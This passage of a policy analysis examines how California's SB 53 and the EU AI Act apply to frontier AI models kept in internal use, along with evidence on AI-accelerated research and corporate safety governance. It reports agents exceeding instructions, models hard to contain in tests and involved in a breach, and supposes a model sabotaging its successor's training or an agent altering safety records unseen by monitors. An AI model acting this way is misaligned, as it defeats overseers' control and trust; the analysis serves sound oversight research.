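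The agent that reached a chatbot in September presents the same difficulty, with less apparent harm. The incidents on federal websites seem to fit the definition even less well, because the agents exceeded their instructions but the public accounts don't describe them deceiving OpenAI or hurting anyone.

The confidential summaries might not have covered the July and September events either. They concern risk from "internal use", and the act's definition of catastrophic risk lists development and use separately. A company could argue that testing or training a model is development, so it never has to send the state a risk assessment for a training run. But running a model in a test could also count as using it. Incident reports cover a frontier model at any stage, whether it is being developed or used.

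Outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI reported any of these events to California, because such reports are confidential. The emergency office must produce anonymised annual reports on incidents starting 1 January 2027. For now, the public depends on what companies volunteer, such as the six reports covered in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and more visibility into internal deployments. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

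OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it asked California to strengthen the act, saying it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A simple amendment would make a loss of control reportable when it materially increases catastrophic risk, whether or not the model deceives anyone or causes an injury.

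### Models that may never be released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources on debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources described systems far more capable than the public ones, and said some had been hard to contain or control even in internal tests. The accounts are anonymous, and outsiders can't check them against the models. But there are many of them, and the incidents OpenAI has published make the concern about containment more credible.

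*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that staff are discussing three options for the companies: keep future frontier models for internal use, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models. Under SB 53, limited access for paying customers is still deployment, so the company would have to publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. If it kept the same model in-house, the public would get no report, and the state would receive a confidential summary of any assessment of internal use.

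Employees' fears are not a critical safety incident, even if they are well founded. A model that resists control in a test might produce one, subject to the same conditions as the Hugging Face breach. The law also protects staff whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents if they tell the Attorney General about company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These disclosures could be the state's best source of information about a dangerous internal model, because the protection doesn't require anyone to have been hurt or deceived.

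Kwon and Casper worry that rules centred on release will encourage companies to keep their most capable models internal, where oversight is weakest. The current state laws probably have only a small effect of this kind. A transparency report costs very little compared with what a successful model can earn. A company might be more reluctant to publish an alarming risk assessment, but bad publicity would deter it from releasing a model with such risks under almost any law. The proposed federal act would create a stronger incentive to keep models internal, because it would ban non-compliant releases without an equivalent sanction for internal use.

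Keeping a dangerous model away from the public may be the right decision, and a law that discouraged it would do harm. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Release rules are flawed because most of their duties do not apply when a model has no customers, even though the company's own use still carries risks. Toh (2026) likewise argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

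### The burden on ordinary research

Researchers make many versions of a model and discard most of them. If a law treated every version as a product, they would spend much of their time on paperwork for systems that never did anything dangerous. Kwon and Casper accept that rules covering too much research could discourage useful experiments. They also acknowledge that companies have trade secrets to protect and that a regulator would need secure facilities and skilled staff to handle detailed reports.

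Suppose a full risk assessment takes five people two weeks, or ten person-weeks. Assessing all 39 versions in the January to September example would take 390 person-weeks over 39 weeks, which is ten people working full-time. A large developer could easily pay for that. But a new version arrives every week and each assessment takes two, so the company would have to retrain less often or let staff use versions before their assessments were finished.

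This is a good argument against requiring a full assessment for every change, but a weak one against telling the state that a model exists. A one-page notice when staff begin to rely on a model, and another when it gains access to training code or the open internet, would hardly slow a company down. The company could save full assessments for changes of that kind. OpenAI goes further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, and favours requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI might gain if its competitors had to bear the same costs, but the proposal still shows that a leading developer thinks such documentation is practical.

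Kwon and Casper suggest that internal systems should meet the same safety and security requirements as comparable released ones. That works well for access controls and monitoring but badly for training a model to refuse harmful requests, because to find out what a model can do, researchers sometimes need a version that doesn't refuse. A rule for internal models would have to allow such versions and require tighter limits on who uses them and what they can access.

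A legislature would also have to decide when research becomes use. One approach in the paper is to base this on what the model does, for instance whether the company relies on its work, whether the model can reach sensitive systems or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria are closely related to the danger, but a regulator would mostly have to accept the company's answers. Kwon and Casper also discuss penalties that could encourage honest answers, such as personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, or a ban on new releases until the company complies. Such a ban would have little effect on a company that didn't want to release anything.

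Another approach is to count the total computation a company uses to run a model. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. If duties began at 10^24 operations, the company could process 5 × 10^11 tokens before they applied. Twenty researchers who each used 10 million tokens a day would take almost seven years to reach the limit, while 2,000 engineers at the same rate would reach it in 25 days.

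Counting the tokens a model processes would separate small experiments from heavy daily use much better than the word "extensively". It would still miss a small team that gave a model dangerous permissions. Automated safety tests also process enormous numbers of tokens, so a careful company might reach the limit before anyone had used the model for real work. Legislators could exempt safety tests, but they would have to define them, and companies would have a reason to describe other work as testing.

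## Whether EU law covers a model that is never sold

The three state laws expressly mention internal use. The EU AI Act does not, so a court would have to decide from its general definitions whether it covers a model used only by the developer's own staff. The Hugging Face breach made the question more pressing. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, Eliška Andrš (2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the breach. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the Act does not cover models they keep in-house.

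The most detailed analysis is *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Pistillo sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act probably covers most internal use, but treats the question as open.

### Models and systems

The Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines a model with other parts that let it do useful work, such as access to files or permission to run code. According to *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), even adding a user interface to a model creates a system. The distinction matters because the Act's main duties concern high-risk systems and general-purpose models. An internal coding agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so the Act would achieve little if it covered the agent only as a system, because the duties to assess systemic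 risk, protect the weights and report serious incidents come from the rules on models.

Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers a company that places an AI system on the market or puts it into service. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", which fits a company that gives its Paris staff an internal coding agent. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for "distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays.

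In ordinary language, a company does not supply a market by giving its own employees a tool. Legislators also named two triggers for systems, placing on the market and putting into service, but only the first for models, which looks deliberate. Pistillo considers a wider reading, based on another EU regulation in which commercial activity includes use in a trader's own business, but acknowledges that it would leave little difference between the two triggers.

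### How Recital 97 may join the two

A better argument for coverage comes from Recital 97, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the Act. When a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". If engineers in Paris start using the coding agent, the company has put a system into service for its own use in the Union. It has therefore also placed the general-purpose model in that system on the market, and the duties for models apply. Kwon and Casper accept this argument too. It would cover most serious internal use, because a model can't do much work until it is built into a system with tools and permissions.

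The recital then makes an exception for a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, if the processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. This exception would be unnecessary if internal use never counted, so it supports the case for coverage. But it also seems to exempt the coding agent in Paris.

The next sentence may bring the agent back under the Act. Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats this as limiting the exception to models without systemic risk. On that reading, a developer could not normally use the exception for a model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

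The European Commission's later *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are less clear. One of their examples of placing a model on the market is using it in internal work that is "essential" for offering others a product or service, or that affects people's rights in the Union. The examples don't repeat the condition about systemic risk, although the guidelines do restate the rule about building a model into a system.

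A model that screens European customers' accounts for fraud would probably fit the Commission's example. A model that designs experiments for its successor is harder to classify. It doesn't qualify if "essential" means that an existing service would stop without the model, but it might if the word means that a later product would not exist without the model.

A developer could object that a recital cannot extend the law, since EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them. Article 2 does not list a company's own use as something that brings a model under the Act, and the "relevant obligations" in Recital 97 might be only those that apply after an actual release. The reply is that "placing on the market" needs interpretation and Recital 97 provides it. Pistillo adds that excluding internal use would produce an odd result, because the Act would cover internal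 systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. This argument has limited force, since most of the weaker systems would have few duties anyway.

The case for coverage seems somewhat stronger, at least when staff in Europe use a model with systemic risk. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the law means.

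### The exclusions for research and development

Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer could argue that a model used only to design and run AI experiments fits this description. A recital in the EU's data protection law supports a broad view of science that includes technological development and privately funded research. Science can also be done on a very large scale, as it is at the Large Hadron Collider.

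Pistillo replies that Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately and leaves it under the Act once the system is in service. To separate the two kinds of research, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats improving a production process as product research. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model deliberately given a backdoor so that researchers can study whether safety training removes it, but not a model that makes the company's training runs more efficient.

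The analogy is helpful but imprecise, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a tonne and a discovery from pure research may become the basis of the next product. The words "sole purpose" are a firmer limit, because a general-purpose model that also writes ordinary software or helps the legal department has more than one purpose.

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. If internal use counts as putting a system into service, the exclusion would end for that system when staff begin using it for real work. The company could still experiment before then, though the Act doesn't specify which activities count as experiments.

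Article 3(63) gives developers their best textual argument. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before market placement. Recital 97 limits this exclusion to models used solely for such activities, but the article does not. A company that uses a model only to help build later models could argue that this use is development and that the article prevails over the recital. The same use can also be particularly dangerous, and the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

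### Training and use outside the Union

A company might train a model in Texas and let only its engineers in California use it. The Act applies to foreign companies only if they have some connection with the Union, and this company has neither supplied anything to the Union market nor put a system into service there. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission tied its examples to the Union market. METR similarly describes the EU's safety duties as applying to models that a developer deploys or will deploy in the EU. The Commission's example of internal processes is less clear on this point, because it mentions the Union only in connection with people's rights.

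Pistillo identifies two other possible connections. Article 2(1)(b) covers people and companies in the Union that use an AI system, which might include a US developer's European staff. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign companies when someone uses their system's output in the Union, for example if the California office sends its research results to Paris.

Both provisions concern systems. Recital 97 extends the duties to a model only if the company makes the system available on the market or puts it into service, and the Act ties both of these steps to the Union. Sending results to Paris would therefore probably not trigger the model duties, but letting the Paris engineers use the system might. A developer that wanted to avoid the question could block access to the system from its European offices.

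### What coverage would bring

Signatories of the Code must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, which the Commission says begins with the main training run. They may continue to develop or use the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. These duties could limit internal use, although each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The AI Office would receive much less information about an internal model than about one on sale. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, and it may learn this before training starts. The notice mainly contains the estimated computing power and how the company calculated it. The detailed model report, which covers capabilities, test results, safeguards and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk, is due only before the company places the model on the market.

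Kwon and Casper therefore expect the AI Office to see mainly a company's general safety framework and its reports of serious incidents. The European Commission's list of documents that providers should submit includes no equivalent of California's regular summaries of internal risk.

This fairly describes the months before a planned release, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument from Recital 97. If putting an internal system into service counts as placing its model on the market, the model report is due before staff start using the system. The AI Office could not consistently rely on Recital 97 to argue that the law covers the model and then treat the report as unnecessary.

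The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, which complicates incident reporting for models. The Commission's guidelines apply the same list of harms to models and add serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights. Reporting deadlines under the Code range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. If the Act covered the models involved in the Hugging Face breach, the breach would have a good chance of qualifying as a serious incident, because the models also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems.

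### A US company that later sells a smaller version

A hypothetical US company has signed the Code. In March 2027 it starts training a model with a trillion parameters, which will take 3 × 10^26 operations. From 1 September 2027, its engineers in California use the model for coding and research. On 1 September 2028, the company begins selling a smaller version in Europe, as it had planned from the start.

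The company's duties depend partly on whether the smaller version is a new model. The Commission treats all of a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, but says techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A version made by compressing the large model's weights looks like the same model, while a new network trained on text generated by the large model looks more like a new one.

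A new network might also fall below the EU's threshold. Suppose it has 50 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^24 operations. The large model wrote one trillion of those tokens, at about 2 × 10^12 operations each, which adds 2 × 10^24. The guidelines count the operations used to generate private training text but not those used to train the model that generated it. The total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, even though training the large model took 60 times as many operations.

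The table compares three outcomes. In the third, engineers in Paris also use the large model from 1 September 2027, and a court accepts the argument based on Recital 97.

| | Smaller version is a new model | Smaller version is the same model | Internal use places the large model on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Commission | None | Around the start of training | Around the start of training |
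| Risk assessment during the internal year | Not required | Required | Required |
| Reports of serious incidents during that year | Not required | Required | Required |
| Detailed model report | None | Before 1 September 2028 | Before 1 September 2027 |

In the first outcome, the company would still have to document the smaller version, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It would also have the full safety duties if the smaller version matched the most advanced models, or if the Commission designated that version as having systemic risk.

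In the second outcome, the model report must describe how the company has used the model, including any use in developing other models. The AI Office would learn those details only as the year of internal use ended. During that year, California would have received summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use.

The Commission might also argue that the large model's work was essential for providing the smaller one, because the large model generated some of the smaller one's training text. That argument fits the wording of the guidelines, but it would be hard to sustain if all the work took place in California.

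The company's plans also matter, because under the guidelines developers should notify if they train a model "with a view to placing it on the market". If the company did not decide to sell in Europe until mid-2028, it could argue that it had no duty to notify in 2027. This gives developers a reason to leave their European plans vague.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had enforcement powers that let it evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

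In its requests, the Office asked companies how they prevent the theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release, according to Unless' *Model access is a supply chain* (2026). None of these questions is about internal use. The Office didn't name the recipients, and it left out some providers it was already in close contact with. It does not appear to have published any decision or new guidance on models that stay in-house.

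The Office could still ask about unsold models, but a company could refuse to hand over documents on the ground that the Act doesn't cover such models. Employees could also tell the Office about their company's unannounced models through its whistleblower tool.

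## The direction and pace of research

The state laws and the EU rules mostly apply once a company has trained a model or started to train one. By then the company has chosen which methods to develop, how much research to hand over to AI, and how many people to assign to safety. These choices affect how dangerous the model may be and how easily anyone could detect the danger. Testing the finished model might reveal some of the consequences, but only after it is too late to change the choices that led to them.

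### How research choices shape later models

Some methods make models harder to inspect. Many of today's models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, so developers can read it for signs of deception. Suppose a team finds that a model solves harder problems if it reasons in strings of numbers that nobody can read. If the company adopts this method, it loses one way of checking every later model, though each might still pass its tests. After a few generations the company couldn't easily go back, because its products would depend on the extra ability.

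Neglecting safety research also has delayed effects. If a reliable test for hidden aims takes two years to develop, a company that needs it in 2029 has to start by 2027. An assessment of the company's 2027 models wouldn't show that nobody was working on the test.

Automating AI research could make both problems worse, because new methods would arrive faster and leave less time to prepare for them. The leading companies want to automate it. Kwon and Casper quote Amodei's remark that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude" and cite OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. They write that a company's internal use of AI determines which products exist later and how soon.

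In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research.

### A successor below the threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a case in which AI research undermines the compute threshold. A developer uses a covered model to discover a much more efficient way of training, then trains its next model with too few operations for it to count as a frontier model. They ask whether a law should cover the new model anyway, and leave the answer open.

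Suppose a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations. The model runs thousands of experiments and helps the company's researchers find a method that achieves the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. The company then uses this method to train a successor from scratch with 8 × 10^25 operations. The old method would have needed 6.4 × 10^26 operations for the same performance, so the successor should be more capable than the first model, even though it is below the 10^26 threshold.

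The operations used in the experiments don't appear to count toward the successor's total, though the original 4 × 10^26 operations would count if the company had built the successor by modifying the first model. An eightfold saving takes about two years at the historical rate of progress, and would take one year if research went twice as fast.

The company stays covered by SB 53 because it "has trained" a frontier model and its revenue is high enough. But most duties in AGORA's copy of the law concern only the company's frontier models.

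| Provision of SB 53 | First model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the model in the safety framework | Yes | No |
| Publish a transparency report on release | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Voluntary |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Probably not |
| Refrain from punishing risk staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |

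The last duty covers the successor because California's whistleblower chapter refers to foundation models of any size. So an employee could warn the Attorney General about a model that the company never has to tell the state about.

The company must still describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using the first model for research. That duty may not cover the successor's dangers, because the act counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves a frontier model doing one of the things the act lists. If the successor helps someone make a weapon, no frontier model has done so. The result might differ if the first model had secretly sabotaged the successor's training, since the first model would then arguably have evaded the company's control.

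The EU rules would cover the successor if the company sold it in Europe, because its 8 × 10^25 operations are eight times the EU threshold. To match the first model with fewer than 10^25 operations, the company would have to cut the number of operations by a factor of more than 40.

Competition would probably push a company at the frontier to use more than 8 × 10^25 operations. If it used the new method with its old budget of 4 × 10^26, it would get a model that the old method could match only with 3.2 × 10^27. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to pass today's thresholds. The gap therefore matters most for smaller models that a company uses internally or trains between its largest ones.

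A legislature could try to cover any model whose training method came from a covered model. It would then have to decide how much the covered model must have contributed when people and smaller models also helped, and whether a third generation of models would be covered too. A simpler rule would apply the duties to all of a company's general-purpose models that perform about as well as its frontier models. Regulators would not need to trace where each method came from, and the compute trigger could stay as it is. But this rule would not cover another company that learned the method but had never trained a frontier model.

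### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

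METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

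*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

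Google DeepMind has given conflicting signals about its own research. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

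*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 29 November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the quality and pace of its recent releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that AI could run the process alone.

The two accounts may be compatible. AI can do much of the work on a new model without raising the overall pace of research, for example if a shortage of chips limits progress. Three of the four models also came out after Argon. But a regulator could not tell from the two accounts alone whether Google's research had accelerated by November.

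*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) directly tests one research skill, designing experiments and learning from them. The model receives a research problem and decides which experiments to run. The same coding agent carries them out for every model, which separates research judgement from programming skill. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, or 120 hours of real time. Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

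The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. A result that took an expert 23 hours of chip time would therefore take the model about 10. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be slight or very large. Since December 2025, frontier models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then.

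The models' final scores show no such jump and have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The two measures can diverge because progress on a task usually slows with time. If an expert's score barely rises in the last 20 hours, a slightly better researcher can reach the same score many hours earlier. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that AI can save computing power on experiments, but weaker evidence that research as a whole has sped up as sharply.

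Models seem less capable when they have to come up with ideas. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had six models write research proposals based on literature up to 2025, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The comparison is somewhat unfair to original ideas, since a good proposal that nobody pursued would score badly.

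Judging safety research may be especially hard to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. If AI becomes good at experiments with measurable results before it can judge safety proposals, a company that automates whatever it can will speed up capability research more than safety research. It would have to move people and computing power to safety to keep the two in balance.

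### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

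On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced two measures that affect the research itself. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

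Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving later models' capabilities. Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. In the essay, he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for a future law.

If a company finished a better model every 30 days, a 14-day wait before its researchers could use each one would keep them on the previous model for 14 days out of every 30. With a 90-day wait, they would always be three models behind. Such a wait slows the feedback from each model to its successors, while a delay to one training run does not.

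The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effects with its own model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports these median delays:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
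| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The group estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can use whatever its researchers learn when training starts in January. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model from January 2027. All the figures are highly uncertain.

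Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That reasonably describes what Anthropic may lose to its competitors, but it doesn't contradict the much smaller estimate of the time the world has gained.

### Did any law require or record these steps?

No US state law required either measure. SB 53 has no rule on when a company may start training or which models its researchers may use. Anthropic also didn't have to tell California about the delay.

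The EU Code of Practice comes closer, because it allows a company to continue development only if the company itself judges the risks acceptable. But that requirement starts with the main training run, which Anthropic had not begun.

As with OpenAI's review before internal use, California could penalise Anthropic for breaking the 14-day wait if the company wrote the wait into its published safety framework. Anthropic could still shorten the wait by revising the framework. As long as the promise appears only in an essay, the Attorney General would have to rely on the ban on materially false statements. That ban might apply if Anthropic had made up the delay, but probably not if it made a sincere promise and later dropped it.

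Outsiders can't easily check either measure. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November, securities law has also forbidden it to mislead investors about matters as important as its next model.

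In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that companies will restrain themselves against their own interests. Amodei had compared METR's monitoring to bank supervision, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. The criticism applies even more to the 14-day wait, since Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and how long the wait lasts.

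### Possible rules on research

A law could require companies to disclose how far they have automated their research, for example by reporting the share of code changes that AI makes without human help, the experiments that AI chooses, and any estimate of the overall speed-up. Companies would need a common method for calculating these figures, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different indexes, and METR's estimates for Anthropic alone varied widely with the method of analysis.

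Regulators would also need to see the uncertainty behind each figure. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. The public statement was consistent with that estimate but made the result sound more certain than it was.

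Companies could also report how much computing power and how many staff they assign to safety, but it is hard to decide what counts. Suppose a company uses 2% of its computing power for alignment research, 5% for filtering its products' output and 8% for training models to refuse harmful requests. It could report 2% or 15%, depending on which of these it counts as safety. A fixed list of categories would help, and changes from year to year would be informative even if the categories were imperfect.

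Requiring notice before large training runs would be simpler. The EU already does this for models that will be placed on the European market. If California had a similar rule, Anthropic would have told the state about the November run and then about the new date in January. But a notice rule based on 10^26 operations would miss the efficient successor and the research that made it possible. A periodic report of all the computing power a company spends on AI research would cover both.

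Amodei goes further and wants companies to assess risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. To apply the waiting period, an agency would have to decide which models have "significantly greater" capabilities, and a company might release many small upgrades to its own researchers and describe none of them as significant. Lifland supports waiting periods but would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

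### Speech, secrecy and foreign competition

Research involves speech, and US courts are wary of laws that compel speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A law that made AI companies justify their choice of research topics could face a similar challenge. A requirement to report the number of chips or staff would be easier to defend because that information is factual.

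A waiting period limits the use of a tool and leaves researchers free to study and publish what they like. Limits on research itself have some precedent. US rules on dangerous pathogens require approval before certain experiments, including some that could make a pathogen resistant to drugs. Those rules apply to a narrow set of experiments, however, and a law that required approval for whole fields of AI research would burden much harmless work.

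Trade secrets are a more practical problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A public report on promising research methods could therefore increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid most of this problem. The public could still receive broad figures, as it did from METR.

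Foreign competition is an argument against slowing down, but a weak one against disclosure, which hardly slows research. Amodei says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By the AI Futures Project's figures, a 60- to 90-day wait could mean losing two to five months, which might be most of a short lead. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers this concern by arguing that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an agreement with China.

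Officials may also judge research badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to the government's lack of technical expertise, and even specialists often disagree. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In the TASTE experiment, researchers disagreed about some proposals even though Baig and colleagues had selected pairs on which agreement was high. An official who had to approve each research programme would often have no clear expert view to follow. Checking whether a company had counted its computing power correctly, or had waited the full 14 days, would require access to its records but much less scientific judgement.

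## Governance and safety culture

A company can delay a training run, as Anthropic did in November, only if someone with the authority to order the delay is willing to do so. Governance determines who may stop a project and whom they answer to. Safety culture concerns whether staff report the problems they notice and whether anyone with authority listens.

Governance and safety culture can both fail while every model passes its tests. Suppose a company lets its head of safety stop any launch, and in January its newest model passes every test. In February the product chief, whose bonus depends on launching on time, persuades the chief executive to give that power to a committee the product chief chairs. In March an engineer discovers that an update has made the company's monitoring software skip a fifth of what its internal AI agents do. A colleague who delayed a launch over a similar fault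 last year lost her team, so the engineer files a low-priority ticket and says nothing more. In April an agent starts altering safety records and the software misses it. Governance failed in February and the culture failed in March, but neither failure changed a model, so repeating the tests in March would not have revealed them.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The letter relies on The New York Times for this exchange. If the account is right, the employees spoke up and the failure was in how the executives responded.

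OpenAI's history also shows that formal authority can be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three board members who focused on the safety of very advanced AI lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune (2024) also reported that Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left for Anthropic the following year and said that safety culture at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

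### How well safety culture predicts accidents

Researchers have tried to measure safety culture in factories, hospitals and power stations since about 1980, mostly with questionnaires. Workers say how far they agree with statements such as "my manager acts quickly when someone reports a hazard". The researchers then compare average scores with injury records.

Jeremy Beus and colleagues pooled many of these studies in 2010. Workplaces with better scores had fewer injuries, and the best predictor was whether workers thought managers were committed to safety. But past injuries predicted the scores better than the scores predicted later injuries, so part of the link probably comes from workers giving their employer lower scores after an accident. The correlations in this field are also modest. A fairly typical correlation of 0.3 means that the scores account for only about 9% of the variation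 in injuries (0.3² = 0.09).

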